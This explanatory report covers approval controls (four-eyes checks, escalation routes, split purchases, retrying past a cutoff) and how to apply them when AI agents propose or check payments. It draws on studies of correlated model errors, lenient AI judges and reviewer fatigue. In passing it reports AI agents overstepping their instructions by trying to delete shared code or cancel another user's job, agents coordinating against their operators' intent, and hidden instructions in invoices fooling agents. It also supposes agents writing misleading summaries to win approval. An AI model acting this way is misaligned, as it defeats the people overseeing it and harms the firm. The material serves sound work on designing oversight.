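Two reviewers who learned the job from the same colleague and read the same screen will often overlook the same thing. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if knowing one reviewer's misses doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same invoices.

Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the wrong invoices, the variance of this number is *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance between the two reviewers is *rp*(1 − *p*). The probability that both miss a given wrong invoice is the product of their separate probabilities plus the covariance:

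*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 20% and no correlation, 4% of wrong invoices get through, which is 0.8 of the 20 on average. With a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 12%, or 2.4 invoices. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, or 4 invoices, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer stops 1.6 wrong payments instead of 3.2, so the amount at which the firm should require one roughly doubles, to $9,600. The firm can reduce the losses again by finding reviewers who are better or who differ more. Halving each reviewer's miss rate to 10% would cut wrong payments to 1.1. Keeping the miss rate at 20% and lowering the correlation to 0.1 would do the same, and may be easier to arrange.

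### Two people can also be dishonest together

The formula covers honest mistakes. The usual argument for the four-eyes rule as a safeguard against bribery is that a briber has to corrupt two officials. If each official would independently take a bribe 25% of the time, both would take one only about 6% of the time.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A player acting as a firm could send an official a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then choose whether to do the firm a favor that cost the official a little and harmed outsiders a lot. The same players stayed together for ten rounds. Some groups had one official, while others had two who decided jointly. The two first chose separately, and if they still disagreed after a second try, they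 had a minute of online chat. If they never agreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two officials, the rate was 47% if each received the full bribe and 42% if they had to split it. Schickora attributes this to pairs being better at working out that returning the favor would bring more bribes in later rounds. A single official more often kept the money and did nothing for the firm.

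Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes rule by adding a second person on the briber's side. The second person made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The rule doesn't always backfire, and its effect seems to depend on details that a company can't easily copy from a laboratory.

How the second person earns money clearly matters. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of players roll dice in private. The first player reported a number, and the second saw it, rolled and reported another. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but these pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, and half of the second players reported a match on all 20 of their rolls. People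 who played both parts alone reported matches 55% of the time.

Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player a fixed €1 per round. This cut reported matches by about half, from 16.3 in 20 to 8.3. That is still well above the 3.3 expected from honest players, so some people will lie purely for a partner's benefit.

The second person in these experiments shared in the gain and had nobody to report to. In a study of 2,506 people in nine countries, by contrast, bribery fell substantially when a separate monitor could detect and report it, because people expected the monitor to expose them (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026, *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*).

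These games involve small sums, whereas a real finance director who signs a fake invoice risks prison. The results are still a reason for a company to keep the checker's pay independent of what the checker approves. A bank that pays both the loan officer and the branch manager a bonus on new loans creates incentives close to those in the dice game.

Checking can also be socially awkward. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) let people report their own performance for money while a leader decided how often to verify the reports. People saw leaders who checked less as more moral, trustworthy and competent. A human checker who wants to get on with colleagues therefore has a motive to approve requests with little scrutiny.

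A company can have an AI agent check the chief executive's payments as often as a trainee's, because the agent has no colleagues to please. But a developer could recreate the problem of approvers sharing a bonus by training both the paying agent and the checking agent to clear as many invoices as possible.

### Two failures at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest and keep about $894 million of principal in an internal account while it processed a restructuring. Instead, it sent the lenders both amounts. *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, by the law firm Armstrong Teasdale, describes the bank's procedure as "six-eye". A maker entered the payment, a checker verified it and an approver gave it a final review, but none of them noticed the error.

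The law firm Cadwalader explains that the payment software sent money out of the bank by default, which made sense because most of the bank's wires go to outsiders. Keeping the principal in the bank required three settings. BTW Media reports that all three people believed one setting was enough, and that the final on-screen warning didn't show the total amount or that the principal would leave the bank.

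Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million from some lenders, according to Midpage (2022). Other lenders kept more than $500 million, and a federal court at first let them. That ruling would have cost the bank $500 million, as Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) notes, but an appeals court overturned it in 2022.

All three reviewers made the same mistake, and a fourth person with the same training, looking at the same screen, would probably have approved the payment too.

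In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). A third employee caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, Fortune (2025) reports. According to Quartz, that employee had spotted a problem with the bank's account balances, and so was looking at different information from the people who had entered and checked the credit.

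No money left the bank, and Citi said its other controls would have prevented that. The Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025) also cites an internal report of 10 near misses of $1 billion or more at Citi in 2024, down from 13 in 2023.

These cases show how maker-checker fails, but not how often, because newspapers don't report the typing errors that checkers catch. In the Revlon case, the reviewers shared a false belief about the software, and nothing on the screen showed them they were wrong. A one-line program that refused any amount larger than the bank's total assets could have blocked the $81 trillion credit.

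### Pairing people and agents

When a company uses an AI agent, the two approvers can be the agent and a person (in either order), the agent and another agent, or two people.

In the most common arrangement, the agent proposes and a person approves. The person can know things that the agent can't look up, such as that the supplier went bankrupt last week, and can answer for the decision afterwards. But a firm that replaces its invoice clerk with an agent may not notice that it has also removed a human check. The manager who used to approve payments prepared by the clerk is now the first person to look at them. For the largest invoices, the firm may need to add a second human approver to keep the protection it had before.

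The approver also depends on what the screen shows. If the manager reads only the agent's summary ("routine payment, matches order"), the manager will tend to miss whatever the agent missed. The Revlon warning left out the amount and the destination, and an agent's summary could do the same. The approval screen should take the amount, payee and account number directly from the payment system and show the original invoice beside them. Even then, a manager who has to approve hundreds of payments will start to skim.

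A person can also propose a payment and have an agent check it, an arrangement that gets less attention than it deserves. An agent can read every payment at any hour, and it should easily catch an entry like the $81 trillion credit. It works best as an extra check after the human ones, with the power to hold a payment but not to release one. If the agent then misses an error, the firm is no worse off than it would have been without the agent, provided that people don't become careless because it is there. But an agent that wrongly holds 5% of good invoices would stop nearly 100 a month at the invoice firm, and someone other than the proposer would have to clear them.

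Requiring a second approver makes sense above a set value. Adding a second human approver to the firm's 20 invoices above $50,000 would cost about $300 a month. These invoices average $100,000, far above the break-even amount of $4,800, so the expense would be justified even if the two approvers' mistakes were highly correlated. The second approver will be more useful if they open the documents themselves and decide before seeing the first approver's decision. For a change to a supplier's bank details, one of the two should phone the supplier.

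### When one agent checks another

Pairing two agents is tempting because it is the cheapest combination. A firm could have a second agent read all 2,000 invoices a month for very little money. The value of that second check depends on *r*.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

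AI judges are also lenient toward models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a much larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. They, too, found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so a firm can't count on newer models to solve the problem.

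*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a number that can be used in the formula for two reviewers, which neither of these studies does. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60.

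If invoice-checking agents had the same correlations and each missed 20% of wrong invoices, a single agent would let 4 of the 20 through and a typical pair 2.1. The best pair would let 1.3 through and the worst 2.7, compared with 0.8 for an independent pair. The typical second agent would therefore catch about half of what the first one missed.

Larger panels help surprisingly little. The nine models together provided about as much information as two independent voters, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people were roughly twice as independent. But many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, unlike a wrong invoice total, so the agents' errors on invoices could be correlated quite differently. A firm can measure this correlation for its own agents by planting errors and counting how often both agents miss the same one.

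Using a different model helped very little in Kohli's test. Pairs of models from the same company had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair came from Anthropic and Google. *Verification Mirage* (2026) is more encouraging. Models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them, and every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

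*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests something closer to a checker's job. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written, then had several models review them. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A small, cheap model from another developer was no improvement. The experiment was small, and even the mixed pair missed 43.3% of the errors.

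Giving the second approver different instructions seems to help less. When Kohli reworded the question, the correlation hardly changed, and when the models had to reason step by step, it rose to 0.46. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The maker of one decision model warns that it may take words too literally, but language models explicitly told to avoid this still repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

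Giving the second approver different evidence probably helps most. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can usefully check work by another copy of itself. The checking copy gets a narrower task, sees where several attempts disagree, and can look up a source or redo a calculation for a single claim. Both copies can still miss the same error if neither examines the claim, or if the available evidence can't settle it.

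For the invoice firm, this means the checking agent should get the order and delivery record directly from the purchasing system instead of reviewing the first agent's summary. It should then add up the lines itself and compare the account number with the one on file. An ordinary program can do much of this, and its failures will have little in common with a language model's. It will miss whatever its programmer didn't foresee, but a misleading sentence in an invoice won't change the checks it runs.

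Deliberate attacks strengthen the case against using two similar agents. Roberts's point about scammers depends on two people having different habits and suspicions. An instruction hidden in an invoice that fools one agent will probably fool a second instance of the same model. Agents have also coordinated with one another when their operators meant to keep them separate, as the AI evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026.

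A second agent is therefore a worthwhile filter for the 1,850 invoices below $10,000, most of which no person would read anyway. It shouldn't replace a human second approver on large payments or reserved matters, though a proposal by Roberts might eventually change that. Roberts suggests that independent companies could review bank customers' large payments and accept liability for any scam they let through. A supplier that offered the same guarantee for its checking agent would have a financial reason to find the agent's blind spots, and would reimburse the firm for any scam the agent missed.

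### Laws that require two people

The European Union's AI Act contains a four-eyes rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station's cameras with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it, along with other duties for high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2, 2027.

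In this report's terms, the software proposes and two people approve. The word "separately" rules out one officer adding a signature after hearing a colleague say the match looks good. But the article doesn't require the two to use different evidence, so a strong resemblance may mislead them both if they compare the same blurred photograph with the same passport picture.

The requirement for two people has a wide exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are among the uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

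European banking law has a much older version of this safeguard. Under Article 13 of the Capital Requirements Directive, regulators may license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. The rule keeps a bank from depending on one person's judgment or honesty, and from having nobody in charge when that person falls ill. It doesn't require both people to approve each loan or payment, so the bank has to set those approvals in its own schedule. Both must also have a good reputation and enough knowledge and experience, so a bank can't count an AI agent as the second person.

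## Sending a decision up the chain

Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority because it exceeds a limit or meets a stated trigger. It helps only if the request arrives before the money is spent and when the approver can respond. In a small office, an employee can ask in person. An AI agent that works through the night needs written instructions for whom to ask, how to reach them, and what to do when nobody answers.

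### From trigger to answer

Public procurement has some of the best-documented routes. A US federal agency that wants to buy from one supplier without competition has to justify this in writing, and the contract's value determines who must approve the justification. Most agencies used these amounts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation in early 2025, before an inflation adjustment:

| Contract value | Who approved the justification |
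|---|---|
| Up to $750,000 | The contracting officer |
| $750,000 to $15 million | The competition advocate, an official who promotes competition in the agency's purchasing |
| $15 million to $75 million | The head of the buying organization, or a designated general, admiral or senior civilian |
| Over $75 million | The agency's senior procurement executive |

The rules also fixed the contents of the justification. The contracting officer had to explain why only this supplier would do, describe the market research and list any other suppliers that had written to express interest. The approver therefore saw some of the evidence against the request, even if the officer would rather have left it out.

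In an urgent case, the agency could award the contract before finishing the justification if waiting would cause unreasonable delay. Such a contract normally couldn't last more than a year, and the agency couldn't use poor planning to justify avoiding competition. A separate procedure covered purchases by officials who had no authority to make them. A senior contracting official could ratify such a purchase if, among other conditions, the government had benefited from it, the price was fair and the money had been available at the time.

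These rules set no deadline for the approver's answer, and the invoice firm needs one. Suppose its agent receives a $24,000 invoice from a new supplier on a Thursday afternoon. A complete route could work like this:

1. The payment software holds the payment, because the amount is over $10,000 and the firm has never paid this supplier.
2. The request goes to the finance manager, whose own limit is $50,000. It goes to one named person because, in a shared inbox, each of five managers can assume that another will answer.
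3. The finance manager sees the invoice, the order, the delivery record, the reason for the hold and the date by which the firm has to pay.
4. The finance manager has two working days to answer. The invoice isn't due for a month, so this delay costs little. A request that is holding up a delivery might allow two hours.
5. On Monday afternoon, the software passes an unanswered request to a deputy. The deputy's limit must cover the amount, and the deputy can't be the person who placed the order.
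6. If a burst pipe is flooding the storeroom and the plumber wants a deposit tonight, the request goes to whoever is on call, who can approve up to a fixed emergency amount.
7. The finance manager examines each emergency payment on the next working day, and either ratifies it or tries to get the money back.

The agent should not be able to declare an emergency, since scammers also press for speed. The firm should count how many payments it approves after the fact, because approving 40 a month without question would raise the agent's limit in practice, even if no one had decided to raise it.

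### Triggers that don't depend on the agent

An ordinary program can check most of the triggers that matter to the invoice firm, including the amount, a new supplier, changed bank details and a missing delivery record. None of these depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong.

Other triggers depend on the agent's doubt. An invoice might charge for cleaning an office that the firm closed last year, or two instructions from the same manager might conflict. No one can list all such cases in advance, so it makes sense to tell the agent to ask when it is unsure. But a schedule that relies only on the agent's doubt gives no protection when the agent is confident and wrong. If a hidden instruction tricks the agent into paying a fake invoice, the agent will probably also see nothing to report.

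Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real examples of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, treating a guess as an instruction. When a user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, it tried to delete copies on a shared server. When another user told it to cancel "my job", it tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

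Anthropic built a separate model to block agent actions that go further than the user wanted, and tested it on 52 real cases of such actions. The model let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. The sample is small, but an agent has to make the same judgment about the user's consent when it decides whether to ask for approval.

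IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For the next 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The remaining 10%, including security changes, go to people from the start.

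The tiers are sensible, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each request is, and it could misclassify some. "Access requests" are in the safest tier and "permission modifications" in the most dangerous, but "please let Dana into the payroll folder" could be either. A program that checks which system the fix would change could catch some of these errors. Dayos has a reviewer audit a selection of the automated requests every two weeks, but the case study gives no error rates.

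The invoice firm can use both kinds of trigger if it lets the agent add requests for approval but never remove one the program raised.

### More requests than reviewers

With a $1,000 limit, the invoice firm has 600 approvals a month, which take 30 hours at three minutes each. If the firm grew to ten times the volume, 6,000 approvals would take 300 hours a month and need about two full-time reviewers. Three minutes is enough for a quick look, but the earlier cost estimates used ten minutes per review. At that rate, the 6,000 approvals would take 1,000 hours a month and need nearly seven reviewers.

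Two reviewers with 150 hours each would also have no slack, so every busy morning would leave a backlog that they could never clear. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from request to answer for a single reviewer is roughly

*t* / (1 − *u*),

where *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of working time the reviewer spends on reviews. With three-minute reviews, a reviewer who is busy half the time answers in six minutes on average. At 90% the answer takes half an hour, and at 99% it takes five hours. The firm would really need a third reviewer.

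Managers may not notice the overload, because reviewers can keep up by reading less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before a failure gets through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one carefully, but after three hundred harmless requests is likely to approve a harmful one too.

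The larger firm can reduce the load in several ways. Of its 6,000 approvals, 4,500 are for invoices between $1,000 and $10,000, and 1,500 are for larger ones.

| Choice | Hours a month | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 6,000 | 300 | Staff time and delay |
| Raise the limit to $10,000 | 75 | $13.5 million goes out unseen |
| Review a tenth of the smaller invoices and all the larger ones | 98 | Most bad small invoices get paid |
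| Approve the smaller ones in batches of 50, at ten minutes a batch | 90 | Twelve seconds per small invoice |
| Approve rules that cover half of the smaller ones | 188, plus time to write the rules | A bad rule keeps causing errors |
| Slow the agent to 3,000 requests a month | 150 | Half of the invoices wait |

Raising the limit is the simplest choice if reviewers rarely find anything wrong with the smaller invoices. Sampling those invoices can reveal recurring flaws. If 1% of them are wrong and a reviewer notices half the errors, a monthly sample of 450 has a 90% chance of revealing at least one. Sampling won't prevent most of that month's losses, but the firm can use the results to decide whether to lower the limit again.

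Batches work best when the invoices are similar. A reviewer who sees 50 bills from the same courier company can easily spot the one for $8,000, especially if a program sorts them by amount. Batching bills from 50 different suppliers gives the reviewer more to skim without making the unusual ones easier to spot.

Approving a rule such as "pay the cleaning company up to $350 a month to its current account until December" is one careful decision that covers many later ones. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank where an agent proposes rules for spotting fraud and analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though the fall may have had other causes. Customers will complain if a bad fraud rule stops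 good payments, but people who wrongly receive money under a bad payment rule have little reason to report it.

Tired users also approve rules that are far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of those rules allowed any command, or almost any. A payment rule therefore needs a named supplier, an amount and an expiry date. In Tencent's coding agent, which IMDA also describes, permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

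Slowing the agent helps when the agent creates the work, for example by searching for new suppliers. An invoice agent can't reduce the number of invoices that suppliers send, so slowing it only moves the backlog. A cap on requests still helps against a deliberate flood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

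### Do people still read what they approve?

Claude Code's manual mode, which asks before running many commands, offers evidence of how people respond to frequent requests. Anthropic earlier reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. A user may reject a plan just because they want a different design, but they have probably read at least some of it.

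For a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and didn't tell them what it was measuring. During a coding session, one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work might do better. Still, about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure, and sending people fewer requests may not be enough to make them read each one.

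The testers were also a poor backup for the automated check, refusing only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

If the invoice firm's managers were equally inattentive, it would have to rethink its limits. If 1% of invoices contain errors, a $15 review breaks even at $3,000 when the manager catches half of the errors, at about $11,000 when the manager catches 13.6%, and at $30,000 when the manager catches 5%. Commands and invoices are different, so the firm shouldn't adopt these figures, but it should measure how many errors its own managers catch.

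Users seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News, but these users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is harder with payments, because the money may be gone before anyone steps in. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

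Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much, is a separate problem from fatigue, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their work. This suggests a finance manager who must explain a loss may be less prone to automation bias than an online worker with no stake in the result.

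But expertise does not fully protect people from bad advice. In a randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave written cases and a language model's advice to 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Doctors who received unaltered advice scored about 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%.

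Reviewing may also erode the skills it requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases where their judgment matters most. A manager who hasn't processed an invoice from start to finish in two years may no longer recognize an unusual one. The firm could have each approver process a few invoices a week without the agent, which would also show whether they and the agent agree.

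### Signs of rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving requests without judging them. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB suggested investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing anything. It also suggested investigating overrides that point to a widespread mismatch between what the agent does and what the institution wants. IMDA adds very short response times and decisions that differ sharply from those of other approvers.

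A low refusal rate could mean that the manager isn't checking requests or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If the agent gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, a manager who receives 600 a month will have no errors to catch in more than half of all months. Response times are a little more informative. A manager who approves a three-document request in four seconds can't have read it, but one who takes five minutes may have been doing something else.

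Planted errors give a clearer answer. Suppose the firm adds ten wrong invoices a month to the queue and blocks their payment whatever the manager decides. A manager who usually notices half of the errors has about a one in 1,000 chance of missing all ten. Reading the ten invoices takes half an hour a month. The FSB draft also recommended rewarding the quality of people's oversight, which the firm could do by counting caught errors instead of cleared invoices in a manager's appraisal.

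### Who writes the summary

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, because people struggle with long logs and raw data. Someone or something therefore has to decide what to leave out, and if the agent does, it is writing the case for its own request.

Anthropic avoided this problem in its automated check by showing the checking model the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's reasons for running them. Anthropic feared that the agent could otherwise persuade the checking model with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". When Anthropic tested a version that included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier commands, the check performed worse. Without them, however, the checking model sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as a job number.

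That test was on a model, and people may need more explanation to understand a request at all, but the risk is similar. The *Singapore Consensus* also warns of attacks that show a human reviewer a harmless-looking summary. For the $9,000 bill from the cleaning company that usually charges $300, the agent could truthfully write that the bill comes from an existing supplier and matches an order, but leave out the usual amount and the fact that someone created the order two hours after the invoice arrived.

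The facts that a program takes directly from the firm's records should therefore come first. As on the federal form, they should include anything that counts against approval, such as a failed match or an earlier refusal. The agent's explanation can follow under its own label. For the largest invoices, the screen could hide the explanation until the manager has recorded a first decision.

Asking reviewers to correct or complete a plan gives them more reason to read it than an approve button they can quickly click. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and an option for the person to change the details before the agent proceeds. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking the approver for a written reason. That would be reasonable for the firm's 20 largest invoices, but tedious if required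 600 times a month.

### When nobody answers

If neither the manager nor the deputy answers in time, the software has to treat silence as either a refusal or an approval. IMDA recommends denying the action when human supervisors are unreachable, or when no approval policy covers it. Similarly, after the automated check in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the run if it is running where there is nobody to ask.

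The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 is a human precedent for the opposite rule. Under it, a company's permit application normally counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline. This protects the applicant from slow officials, who have little to lose by waiting. The invoice firm doesn't need to protect its agent from its managers, because the agent is the firm's own software and the firm itself is harmed by both delays and errors.

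Approving by default can look cheaper, though, if the firm compares only average costs. Suppose a $20,000 invoice offers a 2% discount for payment this week. Refusing by default costs the firm the $400 discount. If 1% of invoices are wrong and the firm never recovers the money, approving by default costs it $200 on average.

This calculation uses the error rate for average invoices, but escalated invoices are not average. If one in 20 is wrong, approving by default costs $1,000. A fraudster who learns that unanswered invoices are approved will send them when nobody is reading, such as on the Friday before Christmas, so the error rate will be highest then. In effect, the agent's $10,000 limit would apply only until the deadline passed.

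Refusal is therefore the better default for most payments, provided that the payment is held rather than cancelled. The software should keep the request open, remind the manager and let the agent continue with other invoices. Shutting the agent down over one unanswered request would delay hundreds of harmless payments.

Some payments, such as wages or the electricity bill for a cold store full of medicine, can't wait. The firm can approve a rule for these in advance, during office hours, that lets the agent pay a known supplier at a known account up to a stated amount even if nobody answers its request for approval. If other requests still time out every August, the firm needs another deputy for that month.

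## Preventing split purchases, repeated attempts and spending through copies

An escalation route only applies to requests that exceed a limit, so an employee can avoid it by splitting one purchase into parts that each fall below the limit. For example, an employee with a $10,000 limit who wants a $24,000 microscope can order the stand, the lenses and the camera separately for $8,000 each, and no request will reach the finance manager.

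*FAR Overhaul*, the current version of the US federal purchasing rules, bars officials from dividing a requirement just to qualify for the simpler procedures that apply to smaller contracts. GSA SmartPay's *Card / Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training*, a course for employees with government purchase cards, counts all the parts of a defined need as one purchase, though it acknowledges that dividing a purchase "might seem logical".

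It can be hard to tell where one need ends and the next begins. The US Army's rule, *Split Purchases*, depends on what the buyer knew when ordering. Suppose a buyer places a $6,000 order on Monday, then gets a $5,000 request from the same customer on Wednesday. Together they exceed the $10,000 threshold that applied until October 2025, but they count as two purchases because the buyer didn't know about the second request on Monday. If the buyer had already received both requests on Monday, placing separate orders would have been a split. The Army also counts a monthly service as one purchase if the buyer knows the yearly total. Similar purchases by several cardholders under one supervisor count together if the total need was known.

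The General Services Administration, which runs the card program, audited its own cards and found that split purchases were still a problem despite the ban, according to Jackson Kelly's *Short Take*.

### Contracts that pile up below a threshold

Auditors find split purchases one at a time, but economists can look for avoidance across thousands of contracts at once. Normally the number of contracts falls smoothly as the amounts get larger. If buyers avoid a threshold, contracts pile up just below it and thin out just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

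Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. Before the reform, public bodies had to let any firm compete for a contract. Afterwards, officials could choose which firms to invite, with a minimum of five, if they expected the contract's value to be below a new threshold. Contracts then bunched below the new thresholds, especially in construction and services. A general preference for round numbers could not explain this, because the economists compared the spread of contract values before and after the reform. In a 2015 draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, they estimated that the number of contracts in the last narrow band below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services.

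Officials may have stayed below the line to save the organization time and paperwork, to avoid personal effort, or to steer the contract to an ally. Each motive produces the same bunching, so bunching alone doesn't show which one was at work. The pattern of winners points to favoritism. Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that the winner was a firm with hidden owners roughly tripled, and an official who only wanted to save time would have no reason to prefer such firms. This evidence applies to the contracts as a group and can't show which ones were corrupt.

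Bunching doesn't prove splitting either. The Czech officials estimated each contract's value themselves, so they could get under the threshold by recording a lower estimate. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) tested for splitting in US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. The threshold for simplified procedures rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in that period, and the bunching moved with it.

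Carril concludes that most of these buyers had been spending less per contract, or giving up some purchases altogether, rather than splitting purchases. The pile was almost identical when Carril looked only at cases where an office had bought from a firm once that year, which excludes offices that split a purchase into several contracts with the same firm. Raising the threshold also added more than 4,000 contracts a year. If splitting had caused the pile, the number should have fallen, because nobody would need to cut a $120,000 purchase in two any more.

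They had a decent reason. Carril's model estimates that the full procedures cost an average of $12,800 per contract, and it suggests that over 82% of the purchases were made by officials whose goals matched their agency's. Countries may differ, though. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) found both reduced contracts and divided ones in Colombia.

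A company that sees many of its agent's orders at $9,900 should therefore investigate before drawing a conclusion. The agent may be splitting orders or choosing cheaper goods, or suppliers may have learned the limit. The company can use Carril's method and lower the limit to $8,000 for a month. If orders then cluster at $7,900 instead, the limit is causing the clustering.

### Trying again until the answer is yes

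Loan officers at a large European bank found another way past a cutoff. To screen a consumer loan, an officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other details, and software used a formula to rate the application from 1 (best) to 24. The software rejected any application rated worse than the cutoff, and the officer couldn't overrule it. But the officer could change the details and ask for a new rating.

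*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 loan applications, for which officers had requested 442,255 ratings. Officers made more attempts when an application had narrowly failed. When the cutoff was 14, they made an average of 2.09 attempts on applications first rated 14, which passed, and 3.23 on those first rated 15, which failed. After the bank tightened the cutoff to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved to the new cutoff, with an average of 1.93 attempts at 11 and 2.76 at 12.

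Some of these attempts must have been honest corrections, but the defaults suggest that many were not. Among loans approved right at the old cutoff, 7.1% of those that had taken one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 12.2% of those that had taken more. In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 for a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000, and the software rejected the loan. The officer raised the income figure slightly and cut the debts to €10,000, and the loan passed. When the officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, the loan failed again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

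The bank paid bonuses for lending volume and didn't reduce them when loans defaulted. Its official records kept only the last attempt, so a reviewer would have seen an ordinary application that had passed. The economists found the earlier attempts in a separate risk system that few officers knew about. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that these incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

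### How an agent could do this without dishonest intent

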